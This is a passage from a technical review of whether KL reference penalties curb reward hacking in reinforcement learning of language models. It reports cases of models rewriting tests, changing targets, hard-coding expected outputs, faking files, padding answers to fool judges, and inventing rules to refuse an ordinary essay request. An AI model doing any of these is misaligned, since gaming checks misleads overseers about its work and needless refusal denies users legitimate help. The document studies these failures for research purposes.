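$$A=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi}.$$

This is the negative of $k_1$, the simplest estimate of KL divergence, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The whole stage therefore pulls the policy toward fixed earlier models. It is meant to recover skills that later training had damaged. It offers little protection against reward hacking, because some of the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, and the policy would copy any exploit they had learned.

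### The case that a fixed test needs no penalty

The argument from rule-checked rewards deserves more attention than the argument from speed because, if correct, it means the penalty no longer has a safety purpose. A learned reward is reliable only near its training data. A program that compares a final answer with the known one has no training data, and it applies the same rule even when the model uses a method that the starting model would never have tried.

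If that rule is right for every possible answer, the proxy reward is identical to the true reward, and optimisation cannot make them diverge. The reference penalty can then only keep the policy away from better answers. It penalises most heavily the answers that the starting model almost never wrote, which is where reinforcement learning has most to add. A reward of 0 or 1 also avoids the problem of heavy tails.

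Lambert gives a current version of this view in his 2026 lecture. He says that verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models" and that the KL penalty is playing a smaller role as a result. He shows a run with β = 0 in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a million answers. The reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose and then wandered, which he calls a healthy shape. The curves show that training stayed stable without the penalty, but not whether the reward remained accurate, because the plotted reward is the one used in training.

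The argument is strong for mathematics. Even Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), who study reward hacking in *Countdown-Code*, accept that matching the final answer is nearly the same as solving the problem, which leaves no natural loophole. A lucky guess or a flawed derivation can pass, but no easy trick works on every problem.

The weak step is inferring that the test stays accurate because it never changes. Suppose a test wrongly passes one in a thousand of the starting model's answers. If it never rejects a good answer, it is right at least 99.9% of the time on that model's answers. The set of bad answers that pass is fixed, but the policy can write them more and more often. By the rare-event bound, a drift of 6.9 nats is enough for every answer to be a false pass, which would make the test wrong every time.

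So distance from the starting model matters for a flawed test too. The argument holds only if the test has no false passes, or if its false passes are harder to find than honest solutions.

Difficult tasks make this more demanding. An exploit gets little advantage when most attempts solve the problem honestly, because it earns no more than they do, but when every honest attempt fails, a single exploit gets all of the positive signal. In a Tmax group of 32 answers, with rewards of 0 or 1, its advantage would be 0.97, against −0.03 for each failure. About 40% of the groups in those runs had no successful answer. Training skips such groups, but one false pass would bring a group back in, with the exploit as the only rewarded answer.

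Some recipes described as rule-checked also use learned judges. The GLM-5 team used both judge models and automatic evaluation systems in its reasoning stage. Kojic and colleagues write that every prompt in their training data has an unambiguous programmatic check, yet their list of scoring services includes a language model that grades free-form outputs. The argument from fixed tests doesn't cover tasks scored by such a judge, because the judge can be wrong about unfamiliar outputs, just as a reward model can.

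A correct test can also omit something that developers care about. In an early run of Mellum 2's Instruct version, which is meant to answer directly, the model began to reason at length inside its answers, often writing "wait" and "actually". The checker did not penalize this, because the mathematics could still be right. A reference penalty would have somewhat limited the change, because the model had already been fine-tuned on direct answers when the run began.

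Kojic and colleagues instead reduced the reward for correct answers that contained such words. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer had 0.6 of them, compared with 7.3 in the run without this deduction. This fix targets the fault directly, but a list of words is another proxy, and a model could in principle learn to ramble with other words.

### How often the tests are weak

The Tmax team's own audit is the best evidence on how far one can trust rule-checked rewards in agent training. Each of its tasks came with an automatically written test. After training on an early version of the collection, the team had GPT 5.6 Sol, a language model, inspect all 14,601 tasks:

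| Main problem found | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The test was too weak, so a model could pass without finishing the task | 76.4% |
| The answer or the tests were visible in the starting files | 10.9% |
| The instructions contradicted the test | 3.0% |
| Other problems | 2.0% |
| None | 7.7% |

These labels are one model's judgement, and a weak test isn't necessarily easy to exploit. Even so, a large share of these "verifiable" rewards probably had false passes.

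The same language model then rewrote the tests or cleaned up the files for 12,440 tasks, and the team discarded 1,036 that it couldn't repair. How much this helped is unclear. On Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of terminal tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 57.2 after training on the original tasks and 65.6 after training on the repaired ones. But the untrained model's score also rose between the two versions of the paper, from 41.9 to 49.4, so the evaluations weren't comparable. Training added 15.3 points in the first version and 16.2 in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. The team also didn't reclassify the repaired tasks, so the share of tests that are still weak is unknown.

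The audit also changes how one should read the KL penalty trial. Ivison and colleagues reported it in the first version of their paper, before the repairs, so the reward that the penalty lowered presumably came from the original tests. If the model could pass many of those tests without finishing the task, a lower reward might mean that it learned less or that it cheated less. Scores on an independent benchmark, with and without the penalty, would have been more informative than the training reward.

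Ivison and colleagues also did what they call a light check for reward hacking in the trained model's benchmark runs, and found two clear cases. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher by analysing it, but imported the key from the cipher's own code. It described this as cheating in its reasoning and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and typed in the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero because the benchmark's tests caught them, but a weaker test during training might have rewarded them.

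*Countdown-Code* measures such behaviour precisely. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives a solution file and a test file, and may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, so the model can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

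Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the proxy reward. Two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six mostly got better at the actual task. This supports part of the case for dropping the penalty, because it shows that models don't always learn an available exploit during training.

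The results changed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were cheats that o4-mini used when it couldn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't cheated before, cheated in over 96% of its answers after reinforcement learning, nearly always by rewriting the test, and its true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, so the effect depends on the model.

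This counts against using a rule-checked reward alone, but it doesn't clearly support the reference penalty. Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their settings, and the experiment doesn't compare training with and without a KL penalty. The natural reference model would also have been the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from examples of cheating. If it cheated at the 1.2% rate in its training data, raising that rate to 96% would require a KL divergence of only about 4 nats.

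Laboratories have seen similar exploits in larger models. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and others, in which a reasoning model trained on coding tasks learned to rewrite grading scripts and override the functions that checked its work. Rule-checked rewards have therefore failed where developers now use them most, in training agents that can run commands and edit files.

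### Better verifiers as an alternative

A developer who finds an exploit can usually remove the reward for it, which works better than discouraging it with a KL penalty. In *Countdown-Code*, every cheat changes something that the model has no reason to change, so a simple comparison of the files before and after detects it. Khalifa and colleagues used this check to deduct 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points from cheating answers. Each deduction brought cheating below 20%, larger deductions worked better, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Under all three deductions, a cheat still earned more than an honest failure, so deducting the full point should discourage cheating further.

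Telling the model not to tamper with the test also suppressed cheating, but with the stricter of two warnings, the true reward fell to zero. Removing the cheats from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true reward of any condition, about 0.78. This filtering requires a reliable check of every example, but only once, before training starts.

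A reference penalty would have to be very large to do the same. If the fine-tuned model cheats 1.2% of the time, as before, and all its honest attempts at a problem fail, holding cheating on that problem to 5% would require a β of about 0.7, which is 700 times DeepSeek-R1's value. A penalty that large would hold back rare correct solutions just as strongly, whereas the file comparison doesn't affect them.

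However, the comparison detects only one kind of cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, the models often wrote solutions that hard-coded the expected outputs of the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a monitoring model flagged 41% of the solutions that passed those tests, up from 4% before any of this training. The cheating code was in the solution file, which the model was supposed to edit, so a check for tampering would have missed it.

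## Experiments that weaken, reset or remove the reference penalty

To find out whether the reference penalty prevents reward hacking, researchers have to train the same model with and without it, then score the results with something more reliable than the training reward. Few experiments do both. *Countdown-Code* had a reliable score but didn't compare penalties, and most developers who varied the penalty tracked stability or the training reward. In some of the experiments that meet both conditions, the penalty made no difference, while in one it raised accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%.

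### A large reward model in the role of the truth

Human judgements cost too much to collect at every step of a training run, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on a proxy's score with PPO and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

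If $d$ is the square root of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. The score rises, peaks and falls. By this formula, the policy has lost everything it gained once the KL is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so the decline set in later.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the decline under best-of-$n$ sampling with a tiny proxy model. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

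Most of the reinforcement learning runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" had no reference penalty. In one experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton added penalties of several strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given distance, penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to where it started, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the run early.

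The penalty can still limit hacking, but the finding is that it did so no better than early stopping. A policy that settles before the peak avoids the decline, just as it would if someone stopped the run there. The penalty has the practical advantage of working without anyone watching the run, but choosing a β that halts the policy in the right place takes much the same knowledge as choosing when to stop.

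The researchers mostly used PPO's default settings and warned that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". The rise and fall itself seems to be general, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers also found it in direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model.

### Similar hacking from β = 0 to β = 0.1

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, then used these models as training judges for policies trained for up to 1,200 steps. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, every policy eventually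 hacked it severely. Most policies reached the training judge's top score while their gold scores fell. A larger training judge delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it.

The researchers then used the largest of these judges with a Llama-3.1-8B policy to compare β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar hacking at every value. Liu and colleagues regard this as consistent with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but the agreement is only partial, because a stronger penalty did stop the policy sooner in the older experiment.

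The small coefficients probably explain much of the failure to contain the exploit. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so if a group contains only two kinds of answer, their advantages differ by at least 2. With a gap of 2, even an ideal penalty with β = 0.1 lets the exploit's odds grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Keeping an exploit that starts with a probability of 0.1% below 1% would take a β of about 0.87. The sweep therefore shows that commonly used coefficients failed to contain this exploit, but it provides little evidence about much larger ones.

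The same study shows that a gold judge can be fooled too. Policies trained on judges that did reason before scoring earned very high gold scores. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found the same trick throughout. The model refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave a 9 to one such refusal, written in response to a user who asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy beat its comparison model about 90% of the time in creative writing. Any experiment that treats another model's scores as the truth could miss an exploit that fools both models.

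### A judge that already has the answer

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The main reward came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge, which saw the correct answer and rated each response's correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned points for following a format. The researchers separately measured success by checking final answers on test problems, which flattery can't change. In a second set of runs, an exact check replaced the judge.

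They compared three treatments: no regularisation, a reference penalty with β = 0.05, and their own method, *gradient regularisation*. It maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength. A long gradient means that a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often sit on such sharp peaks, because true quality shouldn't jump when an answer changes only slightly. To estimate the extra term, the software computes the gradient, shifts the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The reference model plays no part, so the policy can move any distance from its start.

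| Model and reward | Before training | No regularisation | Reference penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 1.5B, exact check | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, language-model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.5B, exact check | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy filled its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags, which led the judge to score them incorrectly. The larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9% without the reference penalty, but with it rose 18 points above the starting model's. When an exact check replaced the judge, the same penalty made almost no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. This is roughly what one would expect of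 a safeguard against a faulty reward, which helps when the policy can exploit the reward but otherwise hinders training.

The smaller model fits this pattern less well. With the judge, the penalty raised its score by only 3.5 points, and results varied by a few points between random seeds. The figures for the larger model come from one run each, but a 54-point gap is unlikely to be noise. The comparison between the two regularisers is less reliable because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune β for these tasks and gave gradient regularisation a higher learning rate, which had worked better for it.

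These runs made one update per batch, so PPO-style clipping had no effect. The penalty's benefit to the larger model therefore can't have come from an interaction with clipping.

Gradient regularisation did much worse when Deng, Huang and colleagues tested it in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). They planted a loophole in the prompts of mathematics problems, trained a 3-billion-parameter model, and measured its true reward with the loophole removed. Every run had a reference penalty of β = 0.001.

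Under ordinary training, the proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With gradient regularisation, the true reward was 0.39 after one pass but also reached zero after two. Deng and colleagues avoided the collapse by restricting updates to directions that the model had learned from a small amount of clean, supervised data, which kept the true reward above 0.5 after two passes.

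Ackermann and colleagues had foreseen that their method could fail this way, by favouring an exploit that sits on a broad, flat peak. A loophole that works the same way on every problem might be such an exploit. A penalty as strong as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's also failed to contain an easy exploit in this experiment, but without a run at β = 0 we can't tell whether the penalty slowed the hacking.

### Learned rewards: instructions, summaries and images

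On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues trained reward models on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano and also used GPT-4.1 Nano to judge the final answers against reference answers. They tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
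| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Reference penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added 4 to 9 points even though every run already had early stopping, which suggests that the two are not equivalent. Part of the gain could be luck, since the penalised method got several attempts with different values of β. But the 3-billion-parameter model had only two attempts, with β at 0.05 and 0.1, and its gain was the largest.

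In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) show how much the stopping point matters. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. With β = 0.01, the policy's summaries beat the human-written ones 55.8% of the time at the best point of training. After 2,000 steps, when training ended, the win rate was 21.0%, not far above the 15.7% from before reinforcement learning. One example from the end of training is a string of fragments separated by slashes. The gold score peaked at a KL of about 100 nats. The gold score also collapsed with β = 0.001.

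Ackermann and colleagues trained the same model as Ono and colleagues on the same task, with the same gold judge, and reached 62.2% with an ordinary fixed penalty. The choice of β is one likely reason for the gap. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β between 0.03 and 0.08, whereas Ono and colleagues tried 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, none of which is in that range.

Ono and colleagues also trained their reward model on fewer comparisons, 116,000 against about 278,000 in the earlier work. When they used five times as many and tuned β again, the ordinary method ended at 63%. Retraining the original reward model on fresh answers during the run gave 57.6%. A better reward could therefore improve a run that had failed despite a penalty of 0.01.

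In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show the trade-off in image generation. They trained a model to draw legible text, with a text-recognition program supplying the reward. After 600 steps, the model's score had risen from 0.58 to 0.92 without a penalty and to 0.86 with one (β = 0.01). A separate model of human preferences rated the images at 9.70 before training, 8.32 after training without the penalty, and 9.89 after training with it. The text-recognition program scored only the text, so the penalty preserved the rest of the picture.

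The researchers then applied a stronger penalty to only the 10% or so of images that the training reward rated much higher than two other reward models did. Combined with reference resets and a bonus for variety, this gave a text score of 0.92 and a preference score of 9.75. Much of the performance lost to the usual penalty apparently comes from restraining outputs that don't exploit the reward.

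*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. As β fell, GRPO produced shorter answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. The paper calls this a tendency toward reward hacking, but bases that on the form of the answers, and a short correct answer may be harmless.

### Resets raised the true reward

Resetting the reference should weaken its protection, since $k$ stages with coefficient β have the same optimum as one stage with β/$k$. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, resets nevertheless produced much better summaries, as judged by the gold model:

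| Win rate against human-written summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The researchers tested whether a weaker penalty could explain the gain. They compared two Pythia 1B runs, one with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and the other with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference. After five stages, the two should share an optimum. Their proxy rewards were similar around step 1,200, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. None of the fixed coefficients they tried matched the run with resets, and neither did the schedule that divided β by the stage number.

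In their explanation, the gradient grows and the reward climbs quickly at the start of each stage. Once the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks, and so does the reward model's error on the policy's own answers. The next stage then starts in a region where the reward is more accurate. On this view, resets indirectly regularise the gradient, and they work only if each stage continues well after the reward stops rising. Longer stages did give a better trade-off between gold reward and KL, but they needed more compute.

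The β/$k$ rule doesn't hold for these runs, because Ackermann and colleagues used TRL's standard KL term, the $k_3$ estimator, as a loss. In the two-answer example, five stages with $k_3$ at β = 0.5 leave the exploit at 99%, while a single stage at β = 0.1 leaves it at 90%. This mismatch can't explain the better summaries, because it would make resets *more* permissive than the rule predicts, but it does mean that a coefficient of β/$k$ wasn't quite the right control.

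The AlpacaFarm runs suggest that resetting the reference does not always help. The researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment three times, each with a new starting model and a new reward model. Resets did worse than a fixed reference in two of the repeats (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%) and better in the third (42.4% against 38.5%), which appears to be the one with the most accurate reward model. Three repeats are weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because a looser restraint helps most when the reward is good.

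### When an exploit and an honest answer score the same

In most of these experiments, the exploit outscored honest work, but with a pass-or-fail test, an honest solution and a successful cheat both earn 1. The optimal policy under a reference penalty then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. On any given prompt, the ratio of cheats to honest solutions among accepted answers is therefore the same as in the reference model for any β, whereas without a penalty the optimal policy could have any ratio.

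Training against a faulty verifier can greatly increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against such a verifier. After only 320 sampled answers per run, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test answers, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% of test answers were correct, down from 30.5%. At the start, 56% of the accepted answers were wrong. An ideal reference penalty would have roughly preserved that proportion, so about 44% of answers would have been correct once the verifier accepted nearly all of them.

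Training can also raise the ratio of honest to dishonest solutions, in which case a KL penalty does harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies how learning on one prompt spreads to others, in a setting simple enough to compute exact gradients. Under some conditions, this spread reduced the share of cheating solutions to about 10 percentage points below the base model's. Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 removed the improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under other conditions, the spread raised cheating from 5% to 100%. The paper concludes that KL "is not a free defense", because it ties the policy to the base model's mixture of honest and dishonest solutions. Before deciding whether to use a penalty, a developer would have to know whether training will make that mixture more or less honest.

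### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Training reward | β compared | When scored | Effect of the penalty on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Reward model | Zero and several others | Throughout | Like early stopping |
| Liu and colleagues | 14B judge | 0 to 0.1 | Throughout | Little or none |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | 1.5B judge with the correct answer | 0 and 0.05 | At the end | +4 and +54 points |
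| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | Exact check | 0 and 0.05 | At the end | −8 and −1 points |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | Reward model | 0 and the best of 0.03 to 0.15 | At an early stop | +4 to +9 points |
| He, Ye and colleagues, text in images | Text-recognition program | 0 and 0.01 | After 600 steps | Kept image quality |

The source of the reward explains the clearest difference. With an exact check on GSM8K, there was nothing for the penalty to prevent, whereas a judge of the same problems could be badly wrong. The reward source doesn't explain all the differences, because both language-model judges could be exploited and the penalty helped against only one of them.

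A β of 0.05 failed in Liu and colleagues' runs and prevented a collapse in Ackermann and colleagues'. The two values aren't equivalent, because Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. As a policy converges on one style of answer, the rewards within a group become nearly equal, and dividing by their standard deviation scales even trivial differences back up, so the penalty never outweighs the reward. He, Ye and colleagues found that removing this division reduced but didn't eliminate reward hacking in their image models, even without a penalty. Coefficients from image experiments aren't comparable with the others, because the KL there is measured over the steps that remove noise from an image.

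The stopping rule alone can reverse a conclusion. Ono and colleagues' baseline was a success at its best checkpoint but had failed almost completely by the end of training. A penalty that only delays the decline will look protective in a short run but useless in a long one. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with four updates per batch, which left plenty of time for any delay to end.

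Model size seems to matter less than reward quality, though the evidence is mixed. On GSM8K, the judge hurt the larger policy more, and the penalty helped it more. But in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The experiments also measure outcomes differently. GSM8K answers can be checked exactly, so a collapse to 1.9% there leaves little doubt. A win rate judged by GPT-4.1 Nano is less certain, because that model's preferences also trained the reward model. A policy that exploited a weakness shared by the judge and the reward model would seem to have improved.

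The experiments also differ in their step limits, which bears directly on the confusion between the two constraints. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used PPO's clip, and Liu and colleagues made four updates per batch, so their clip could take effect. In both cases, the reference penalty added little or nothing to the trade-off. Ackermann and colleagues' runs did not rely on clipping, and there the penalty helped. This may be a coincidence, since the clip in Liu and colleagues' runs clearly left a great deal of hacking for a penalty to prevent. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether a working step limit changes how much a reference penalty helps.

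### An experiment that would separate the two constraints

Settling this would take an experiment that varies the step limit and the reference penalty independently and trains a model with every combination. None of the experiments described here does so, although one elsewhere in the literature may. He, Qu and colleagues' sweep held the total weight of the two penalties fixed, so shifting weight from the reference model to the last policy changed both at once. The closest work may be GRPO-Guard, which *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists among the remedies for reward hacking in image models. GRPO-Guard fixes a failure of PPO's clip, so it changes the step limit and takes reward hacking as the outcome.

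A useful version of this experiment could combine each of three step limits (none, loose and tight) with each of four values of β. Every run would need several updates per batch, and an explicit penalty toward the last policy would make a cleaner step limit than the clip. The reference model should stay fixed, with its penalty in the reward as $k_1$. The largest β should be far above where most sweeps stop, because in theory containing the exploit takes a β of about 0.4 for each point by which the reward overrates it.

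Researchers should use a reward that a policy can exploit, on a task where they can check whether the answers are correct. The GSM8K judge fits well. They should train long past the peak in accuracy and record accuracy, proxy reward and the KL from both comparison models throughout. They should also use entropy and gradient size to identify collapses and count them separately, so that they don't mistake a run that broke down for one that learned to exploit the reward.

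If the exact analysis of small steps holds in practice, a tighter step limit will only delay the fall in accuracy. Different step limits should then give the same curve when accuracy is plotted against the KL from the starting model. If a tighter limit gave higher accuracy at the same KL, the path of training would matter as well, as Ackermann and colleagues' results with resets suggest. Stability tuning could then affect safety in a way the simple theory leaves out.

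Such an experiment would need only modest compute. With three random seeds, it would take 36 runs. Ackermann and colleagues trained their smaller model against the GSM8K judge in 84 minutes on eight GPUs, using the slower gradient-regularised method. At that speed, all 36 runs would take about 50 hours, or about a week if each run were three times as long.
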